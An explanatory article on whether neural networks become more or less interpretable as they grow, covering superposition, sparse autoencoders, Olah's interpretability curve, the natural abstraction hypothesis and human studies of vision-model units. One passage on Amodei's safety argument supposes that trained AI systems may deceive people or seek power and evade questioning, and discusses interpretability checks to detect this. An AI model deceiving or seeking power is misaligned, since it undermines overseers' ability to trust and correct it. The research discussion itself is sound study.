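# Whether neural networks become harder or easier to understand as they scale

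## What is meant by scale and by understanding a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers write the arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good enough. Such networks translate, write software and prove theorems, but the people who train them mostly cannot explain how. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work that out, and those in its mechanistic branch do so by examining the network's internal parts to find what each one computes.

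Networks have also grown, from millions of parameters in the image classifiers of the mid-2010s to many billions today, and researchers disagree about whether growth makes them harder or easier to understand. A bigger network has more parts, which can be tangled together in more ways. But because it is better at its task, it may also learn cleaner concepts that are closer to the ones people use. The disagreement drew wider attention in October 2026 over a 26,000-word blog post in which Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that the tangles follow a logic researchers had been misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's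 internals. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since any given part might be easy to understand even if nearly all the parts are not yet understood. Much of the argument about size similarly involves claims that are compatible, so the terms need to be defined carefully.

### Inside a trained network

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. The attention parts of a layer bring in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" might start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose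 those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the program produces a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, slightly adjusts every parameter to make that token more likely, and repeats this over a large part of the internet.

Engineers know the hardware and the matrix multiplications exactly, but, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, they don't know what procedure the tuned parameters carry out.

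A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually replaces a negative result with zero, and outputs one number, its *activation* on that input. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 for a photograph of a blank wall and 7 for a photograph of a hoop. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

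A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and found a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, so each represents one feature. But researchers generally take a feature to be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

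They need the more general idea because many neurons make no sense alone. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used it to illustrate the *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several unrelated things, and said explicitly that it was not detecting something cats and cars have in common. Cammarata, the essay's second author, has since re-examined InceptionV1 and now argues, according to *Media Monitor*, that a neuron responding to cars and cats is detecting a V shape found in both. Whoever is right, things that seem unrelated may have a relation nobody has thought of yet. If such neurons are in fact polysemantic, the connections between them are hard to interpret, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible links.

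The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, and in the next layer the car feature lies spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom turn up together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to do by hand. Suppose a network has room for one number, *h*, and must record two yes-or-no features, say "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". Let

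*h* = French − dog.

A value of 1 then means French, −1 means a dog, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently in a fraction *p* of texts, this happens in *p*² of them. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately then recovers 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when *p* is 1%. A linear readout recovers half the variance, however rare the features are.

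Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at right angles, with no overlap, in a space rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons respond to both features, yet rotating the space back separates the features perfectly. So counting the polysemantic neurons in a small and a large network would not show which has more superposition.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is one of two tools for extracting features that come up constantly in this literature. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE is trained to reproduce the original activations while keeping most dictionary entries at zero on any one input, in the hope that the remaining entries match the network's own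 features. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), mentions a feature found this way that represents genres of music that express discontent. An SAE never reproduces the activations exactly, and the part it misses remains unexplained.

To use a *linear probe*, a researcher first chooses a property to look for, such as whether a sentence is in French or English. The researcher records a layer's activations on thousands of sentences in both languages and fits a weighted sum of the activations that distinguishes the two. If the sum also works on new sentences, the layer carries the information, though the network may not use it. A poor score does not show that the information is missing, since a linear probe applied to *h* above would do badly on two features that are both present.

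A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

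### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute, meaning the total arithmetic used in training. A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token of text, so an experiment can't change the number of parameters while keeping both the data and the compute fixed. A network with ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute to train on the same text, or can train on only a tenth of the text with the same compute.

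Models also differ in capability, or how well they perform tasks. Capability tends to rise with scale, but developers can also raise it without adding parameters, by training a model further on instructions, human ratings or worked reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann credit such methods with part of the recent progress. Models differ too in architecture, the plan by which their parts connect, and in training objective, which may be to label photographs, predict the next token or produce answers that raters prefer. InceptionV1 and a current chatbot differ in all these respects, so if the chatbot's features look cleaner, size is one of six possible explanations.

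Models from the same company and year are a better match, but the developer may well have trained the small one on different data, and often doesn't publish enough for outsiders to tell. The cleanest comparisons use networks with the same architecture and training text that differ only in size. Even then, the larger network is also more capable, so a difference between the two could come from its size or from its greater capability.

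Comparing models of different sizes can also mean changing the tool used to study them. An SAE with a fixed dictionary will probably capture a smaller share of a larger model's features, but a researcher who enlarges the dictionary to compensate has changed both the model and the SAE. Enlarging it can also take a lot of compute, since an SAE may be orders of magnitude larger than the model it is meant to explain, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024).

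### Four senses of "understandable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Lipton distinguished being able to take in a whole model at once from being able to explain each of its parts. A decision tree may have a plain-English test at every branch and still be so deep that a compact neural network is easier to take in as a whole. For networks that grow, it helps to divide the idea of interpretability into four parts.

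*Legibility* is how clear a single part of a network is to a person. The curve detectors are easy to understand, while the cat-and-car neuron is hard to understand, or at least its legibility is disputed. The inverted-U hypothesis, which holds that understandability rises with capability and then falls past human level, is largely about legibility.

*Coverage* is how much of the network anyone can explain. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish it from the depth of a description, since a researcher can understand one circuit in detail and know nothing about neighbouring circuits.

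*Labour* is the effort needed to explain what a network does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated this at a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words. Better tools could reduce that time without making any part of the network more legible.

*Prediction* is whether the explanation holds on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues include this in their definition of understanding, along with success at practical goals such as controlling the network. The Dallas experiment was a small test of prediction because the researchers fixed their labels before measuring the effects of the swap. An explanation that is easy to read still needs this kind of test. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

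These can change in different directions as a network grows. Suppose researchers have explained 900 of the 1,000 mechanisms in a small model and 100,000 of the 1,000,000 in a large one. Suppose also that each explanation takes an hour and that a typical answer draws on ten mechanisms picked at random.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms explained | 900 | 100,000 |
| Share explained | 90% | 10% |
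| Mechanisms unexplained | 100 | 900,000 |
| Hours of labour | 900 | 100,000 |
| Chance that all ten mechanisms behind an answer are explained | about 35% | about 1 in 10 billion |

Understanding has grown more than a hundredfold if measured by the number of mechanisms understood, but it has fallen from 90% to 10% if measured by the share understood. The last row is too pessimistic as a forecast, since in practice researchers explain connected mechanisms together and start with the most important ones, but it shows how quickly a low share can hurt prediction.

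Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. That would put the share of features found at 3% or less. The total is a guess, and the number found is also uncertain because an SAE can split one feature of the network into several dictionary entries. Researchers also have no agreed way to count mechanisms.

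### Why the direction of the trend matters

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that understanding networks matters for safety. Training might give an AI system a tendency to deceive people or to seek power, and questioning a deceptive system is an unreliable way to find out. He therefore wants to inspect its internals with something like a medical scan that would reveal such tendencies directly. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If networks become harder to understand as they grow, the scan will work less well just as the need for it increases, whereas if they become easier to understand, scaling will partly help with the inspection.

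How much a falling share of explained mechanisms would matter depends on the check. An alarm for one known kind of deception needs a legible signal that still works on new inputs, and Sharkey and colleagues think even shallow, correlational descriptions could be useful there. Showing that a network contains no mechanism for deceiving its users is much harder, because one could be among the 900,000 mechanisms still unexplained.

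Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards the narrower kind of check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, but over the past year has turned to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to read their activations.

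## Theoretical arguments about how size affects understanding

Much of the optimism about understanding larger networks goes back to a graph by Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. Evan Hubinger wrote up the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long conversations with Olah, who called the post a "pretty accurate description" of his views.

### Olah's curve

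The graph plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. The far left shows very simple models such as linear regression, which is easy to interpret because it gives each input one coefficient. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret. Olah argues that they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they rely on confused concepts that only roughly match the right ones. For example, a network with too few units to recognise a dog from every angle might combine fur, grass and collars into a rule that often works but matches no concept a person would name. Later writers called this part of the graph the "valley of confused abstractions".

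Stronger models can represent the proper concepts, which become crisper and more like the ones people use. Olah expected this to continue until about human-level performance. Beyond that, he supposed, the concepts would stay crisp but become less and less like human ones. The inverted-U hypothesis describes the part of the graph to the right of the simple models, where interpretability climbs out of the valley, peaks near human level and then falls.

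The horizontal axis is capability, which can rise while size falls. Hubinger's example of the climb in interpretability is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. InceptionV1 is also more accurate, but it has only about 7 million parameters to AlexNet's 60 million. So interpretability could rise with capability even if adding parameters to a network doesn't make it easier to understand.

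Olah didn't expect a legible network to be quick to understand, either. He imagined translating a network into code that people could read, and thought the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, would sit on the curve. Olah replied that he could only speculate, but he hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort. He pictured the curve's final fall as the stretch where concepts are extremely useful to anyone who absorbs them but take more and more work to absorb.

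Hubinger thought the fall might occur only because the human overseer was working without help. If AI systems helped the overseer, interpretability might keep rising or level off. This could well be right, but the vertical axis would then measure what a person can understand with help from AI systems, which may themselves be hard to check, rather than what a person can understand alone.

Daniel Filan, another commenter, doubted that human-like concepts would help as much as the curve suggests. People find their own concepts easy to understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to identify those concepts in a brain's wiring and chemistry. A network near the peak might likewise use familiar concepts that nobody can extract from its weights.

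The claim that networks become easier to understand as they get stronger needs a different test from the claim that they become harder to understand once they far surpass people. Finding that stronger networks have no clearer features than weaker ones with the same design and training data would be evidence against the first claim. The second would be in doubt if, for example, a chess program far better than any person turned out to use only concepts that grandmasters already have.

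### Other explanations for the climb

Olah later played the graph down. In the discussion under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post asking whether the curve applies to language models, he wrote that he had made it for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition" and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He did still think that models in some cases become harder to understand and then easier, and gave a sequence of image classifiers:

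- A model that reads handwritten digits and has no hidden layer (no layer between input and output) is easy to understand.
- With a single hidden layer, it is very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are perhaps slightly easier when their training images are digits or tiny photographs.
- AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few neurons that make sense to people.
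- InceptionV1 seems easier again.

He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic. Later systematic experiments with human participants found no improvement with scale among vision models. The training data also changes along the sequence, from digits to a large and varied collection of photographs, so limited capacity is only one possible reason for the improvement he observed.

Overfitting may also explain why the later networks seem to have clearer features. A model overfits when it learns the quirks of its training examples instead of general patterns, which is easier with a small set of digits than with the large set of photographs used for the later networks. Alternatively, the later networks may have less superposition, which would make their neurons look cleaner without bringing the underlying features any closer to human concepts.

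These causes could interact. An overfitted feature detects one specific case, so it is rarely active, and rare features are the easiest to store in superposition. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) examined this link because the company's earlier toy models of superposition had assumed unlimited training data, which rules out overfitting. The odd rules of thumb in a weak model might encourage superposition in the same way. Finally, the trend could be a peculiarity of vision models, or of the few Olah studied. He suspected a mix of several causes, and different results would count against each one.

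| Explanation of the climb | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | A wider network trained on the same data has equally confused features |
| Overfitting | The features stay confused when the same network gets far more data |
| Superposition | The features stay confused after researchers separate the overlapping directions |
| Overfitting that causes superposition | Overfitted networks have no more superposition than others |
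| Quirks of vision | Language models show the same valley and the same climb |

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought the last row was already evidence against a general curve. Tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but researchers found that one-layer transformers (the architecture behind language models) are fairly easy, and easier than large ones. A defender of the curve can reply that a one-layer transformer belongs with linear regression on the far left, and that today's large language models are still in the valley. But this makes the curve nearly impossible to refute unless someone says in advance how strong a language model must be to leave the valley. Another participant in the discussion suggested that tiny transformers are easy because their input is discrete. Text is already divided into tokens, whereas an image model has to use many parameters to turn pixels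 into anything meaningful.

Another suggestion was to change the vertical axis to the total capability that people can interpret. This total could be greater for a large model than for a tiny transformer, even if it is a far smaller share of the large model's capability.

### Superposition and width

Olah thought superposition was "really the driving force" in language models, because each of their features is typically active on a much smaller share of inputs than a vision model's features are. The effect of size on superposition depends mostly on the model's width, the number of dimensions in its activation vectors.

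Two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions typically have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/√*d* in size, which is 0.1 when *d* is 100 and 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. If the axes are turned so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d* and a typical coordinate is about 1/√*d* in size.

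Suppose a researcher measures one feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, while *k* other features are active at strength 1. Each other feature adds a positive or negative error of about 1/√*d*, and together the errors come to about √(*k*/*d*).

| Width | Overlap of two features | Other features active | Error in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.5 |
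| 10,000 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.5 |

A researcher trying to tell whether a feature is present (1) or absent (0) would be wrong about one time in six with an error of 0.5, and almost never with an error of 0.05. But the wider model loses this advantage if it also has a hundred times as many features active at once. Whether width helps in practice depends on how fast the number of active features grows, which can't be determined from geometry alone.

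*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyzes the case where both numbers are large. A network needs a critical width to represent all its features, and this width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. Extra width reduces the error only weakly below this threshold, but above it the error falls in inverse proportion to width and rises roughly with the square of the number of active features. The rough calculation gives the same result, since if each of *k* active features in a network of width *d* has a squared error of about *k*/*d*, the total error is about *k*²/*d*.

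Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that falling interference is an important reason why larger language models make better predictions. They trained toy networks to compress up to 10,240 features, some more frequent than others, into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training shrank or enlarged the weights. With weak superposition, a network represented the most frequent features cleanly and dropped the rest, so its error depended on how common the dropped features were. With strong superposition, it kept all the features, and its error came from overlaps between them. This error fell in inverse proportion to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

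They next examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. In the last layer, which converts activations into scores for the next token, the average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The part of the prediction error that depends on size fell in inverse proportion to width raised to the power 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04. The theory of strong superposition predicts a power of 1. In conference slides for the paper, they fitted the effects of width and depth separately, and the power for width was 0.98. Under weak superposition, the error should barely fall as a network gets wider, because the frequency of a token is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

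If Liu and colleagues are right, larger language models still rely on superposition rather than giving each feature its own neuron. Among their toy networks of equal width, those with more superposition had lower error, and the researchers recommend encouraging it. Their results are more encouraging for tools that look for directions than for tools that examine single neurons, because the directions interfere less as a model widens. But a wider model also has many more directions to find. In the toy networks, the number of features that could be stored with small overlaps was about half the square of the width, or roughly 5,000 at a width of 100 and 50 million at a width of 10,000.

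Clarity also improves slowly with size. Liu and colleagues infer from figures for Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models, that the number of parameters rises as about the 2.5th power of width. A hundredfold increase in parameters therefore makes a model only about six times wider and reduces the overlap of two random directions by a factor of about 2.5. They add that developers seem to have grown models beyond 70 billion parameters mainly by adding layers, which does not reduce overlap.

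The language-model evidence is limited because it uses tokens as features. Vocabulary size grows little as models grow, so the measurements cannot show whether interference also falls among the concepts a model learns, whose number may grow. Shi and colleagues object that measurements of the last layer do not identify what drives the improvement in the rest of the network. They suggest changing the width or the feature statistics and testing whether interference predicts the change in error. If it did not, the matching exponents could be a coincidence.

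Superposition may not affect all features equally. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) treats features as competing for a limited number of neurons. It assumes that a network's total capacity for isolating features in single neurons grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and that the features most useful for the task are isolated first while the rest remain mixed. A researcher who picks out the clearest neurons would then find clearer neurons as networks grow, while one who samples neurons at random might see no improvement. The paper matched neurons between networks and found regular trends with size in trained networks but none in untrained ones, so the matching procedure alone did not create the trends. Evidence that all neurons become clearer with size, or that all become less clear, would count against this account.

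### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Even perfectly separated features might mean nothing to a person. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (John Wentworth, 2021) gives the main argument that they will mean something. Here, an abstraction is a short summary of a complicated system that keeps the information needed to predict things elsewhere. A gear is made of many moving atoms, but its effect on the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. The exact positions of the molecules in a box of gas soon become impossible to predict, but their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay fixed.

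Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems have such short summaries, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

Different predictors can be expected to agree because they are predicting the same world. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out any effect a hair might have had on it. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost anything else that had to deal with the cat. A model too weak to find these summaries would use something worse, and a stronger one would find them. This would explain the climb on Olah's curve. It also suggests that the climb comes from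 better prediction, whether or not more parameters caused the improvement.

The hypothesis implies less about the fall. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) notes that a very strong version predicts no fall at all, because human concepts would already be the best available, but calls this unlikely in areas where people have little experience to draw on, such as quantum mechanics. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out in a comment that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. An AI system might likewise discover equally natural ideas that nobody has had yet. The same reader distinguished a "unique" version, in which each subject has one natural set of concepts, from a "useful" version, in which there are several good sets and people happen to use one.

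Wentworth answers that natural abstractions are discrete. People who have never seen snow lack the concept, but on first seeing it they would recognise it as a distinct thing rather than form a slightly different concept. He expects AI systems' unfamiliar concepts to be like this, so people could learn them. He makes an exception for systems with so much hardware that their abstractions would not fit in a human brain. So even on his view, models should eventually become harder to understand, though perhaps long after they pass human level.

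He proposed an experiment for each claim. Researchers could simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether a few numbers capture everything that affects distant parts of it. They could then test whether people recognise those numbers as familiar concepts. Finally, they could train various models in a simulated world whose abstractions they already know and check whether the models learn those abstractions. Failure at any step would count against the hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* describes mixed results from existing networks. Image classifiers often develop similar circuits, but networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra learned different representations even when they shared an architecture and saw the data in the same order.

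### The case for more and stranger mechanisms

The pessimistic argument is that larger networks learn more concepts, and also concepts that are alien to people. A larger model can learn rarer things, such as the street plan of a small town or the habits of one minor poet, and each may need its own features and connections. Even if each of these were easy to understand, there would be too many to study. This argument from number would be weaker if a larger model used fewer mechanisms than a small one across the same range of tasks. That is possible, because a general rule can replace many special cases. For example, a small network might memorise sums that a bigger one works out by carrying digits. But the bigger network would probably use the space it saved to learn something else, so a single task could become easier to explain while the whole network became harder to explain.

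People use abstractions partly because their brains are small. A commuter thinks in terms of "rush hour" because nobody can keep track of every car. A system that could track them all might predict the journey better without that concept. A system that could hold more variables in view at once might also form summaries too large for a person to grasp. If so, more computing power would move a model away from human concepts, toward both finer detail and larger summaries.

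Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as calling the thinking of AI systems "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and takes him to expect it to become more alien as the systems gain power. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at about 10–20%. If he is, Wentworth thinks interpretability could offer at best weak correlations that don't generalise well, however good the tools became.

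Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping and easier to test. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, since any good predictor must model electrons as part of the world. He expects an AI's concepts about actions to match human ones less well, and concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings to match least. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand, and an AI system may have nothing like human effort.

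So Yudkowsky would be wrong if capable models had human-like versions of these self-referring concepts as often as they had human-like concepts of physical things. But another commenter pointed out that a system that predicts people has to represent human values, whether or not it shares them. The same goes for effort, since a language model trained on human writing would need to represent what people mean by "easy". Finding that concept in the model's activations would therefore not be enough to refute Yudkowsky. Researchers would also have to show that the model uses it when choosing how to do its own tasks.

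## Tests with human participants on vision models

If stronger networks form clearer concepts, people should find it easier to work out what the parts of a stronger network respond to. Vision models suit this test because participants can take in a page of photographs at a glance and need no knowledge of neural networks. The experiments measure how easily people can understand individual parts of a network, not how much of the network can be understood this way.

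### The forced-choice test

Most of this work uses a test that Judy Borowski and colleagues designed. The researchers pick one unit of a network, meaning a neuron or, in a convolutional network, the average output of one filter. The right side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate the unit, and the left side shows nine that activate it least. Two new images appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that goes with the images on the right. For example, if the nine images on the right show striped objects, the participant should pick a zebra over a horse. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

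Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, were the first to use the test to compare networks across scale. They chose nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet and others on 400 million captioned images. There was reason to expect scale to help, because a network with more units might need less superposition, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

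The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit. More than 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks for attention and repeat participation. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Networks with more parameters or more training data were no easier to understand. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and participants scored lower on the newest designs. When the researchers replaced the example photographs with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, participants scored lower for every network, and their scores seemed to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

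The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The oldest network they tested, InceptionV1, is also the last in Olah's informal sequence of increasingly clear classifiers. Their results therefore don't contradict the improvement he saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1, but they suggest it stopped there.

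A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with images that still activated the unit very strongly, at around the 99th percentile, and accuracy dropped sharply. Units that were easy in the original test were often hard in this one. Participants could apparently recognise the images that activated a unit most, but could not predict much about how it responded to others.

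### An automated version for 835 networks

The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units. To cover more, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a new image *q*, let

Δ(*q*) = average similarity of *q* to the strongly activating images − average similarity of *q* to the weakly activating images.

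If *q*₊ is the correct choice and *q*₋ the wrong one, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*₊) − Δ(*q*₋)]).

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human answers. If the two images look equally close to the right-hand set, the bracket is zero and *p* is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new images.

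These scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 across units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human answers. The researchers also used the program to pick out untested units that it rated very easy or very hard, and new participants largely agreed with the ratings.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6, so accuracy accounts for at most roughly a third of the variation between networks. The clearest units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, but some networks also have a large group of units that score barely above chance, and these unclear units account for most of the difference in averages.

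Within networks, wider layers scored higher, as superposition would predict. But later layers also scored higher than most earlier ones, and Zimmermann and colleagues caution that depth could explain some of the apparent effect of width.

They also followed one network, a ResNet-50, through 100 passes over its training images. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined while its accuracy kept rising. The network's size, architecture and training images stayed the same, so none of them can explain the decline. The researchers suspect that the network first learned detectors for colours and simple shapes, and later replaced them with detectors for more complex things. If so, the decline may not be the kind of confusion Olah had in mind. A detector for bicycle wheels seen at an angle could match a human concept and still be harder to guess from nine photographs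 than a detector for blue.

Another automated measure gives partly different results. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) feed the image patches that most activate each neuron to a separate model trained on images and text, which represents patches with similar meanings by similar vectors. They use these vectors to calculate how clear, polysemantic or redundant each neuron is. Vision transformers (transformers that process images) usually came out less interpretable, but so did the smaller or less accurate convolutional networks. So for convolutional networks, even the direction of the trend may depend on the measure.

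### Right answers by elimination

A participant can pass the forced-choice test without knowing what a unit detects. In one trial, the weakly activating images made it clear that the unit was not a corn detector, while the strongly activating ones had nothing obvious in common. A participant could rule out the new image that matched the weakly activating set and choose the other. The automated score also rewards this strategy, because Δ(*q*₋) falls when the wrong image resembles the weakly activating ones.

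*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-B/32. It replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking of 50,000 images. These mid-ranked images carry almost no information about what the unit detects, so participants should have scored 50% if the test measured only understanding. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

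In the 2023 experiment ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its score, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 and so reverses the ranking. But a network with a higher baseline also has less room to improve on it. Suppose that participants solve some trials by elimination and guess the rest, which gives a baseline of *b* and a share of wrong answers of 1 − *b*. Now give them informative images, and suppose they understand the unit in a share *k* of the trials they would otherwise have guessed. The share of wrong answers falls to (1 − *b*)(1 − *k*). If *a* is the share of right answers in the full test, then

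*k* = (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, *a* | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images, *b* | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, *a* − *b* | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share understood, *k* | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Either correction removes ResNet-50's clear lead, but only subtraction puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The baselines are uncertain by about two points in each direction, so the data can't reliably rank the two networks.

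The flaw also weakens the 2023 finding that scale makes no difference. The two baselines differ by more than six points, twice the gap between the original scores. Nobody has published baselines for the other seven networks. If larger networks tend to have lower baselines, as ViT-B/32 does, the raw scores could hide a modest benefit of size.

### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong image. They also tested SAE features instead of single neurons, because the amount of superposition may differ between networks and make some networks' neurons seem harder to understand than their features.

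They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned to label photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

To test comparable features, the researchers took 559 photographs from different categories. For each network and photograph, they selected the three features that mattered most when a simple classifier used the network's output to label the photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per network. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that activate it, with heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature is active.

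In the clicking task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. Their score, called *localizability*, is 100 for a click on the most active spot, 0 for a click on the least active spot, and 50 for a click where activity equals the image's average.

In the other task, participants described the feature in a short sentence. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well the description matched the active parts of the nine photographs, and called this match plausibility. Chance is about 0.19, and scores went up to 0.35. They also measured how closely different participants' descriptions of the same feature agreed. The results come from 377 participants who passed the quality checks and gave about 13,400 responses.

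| Network | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

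ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on localizability and agreement. Informal impressions that one network's features look clearer than another's may therefore be unreliable.

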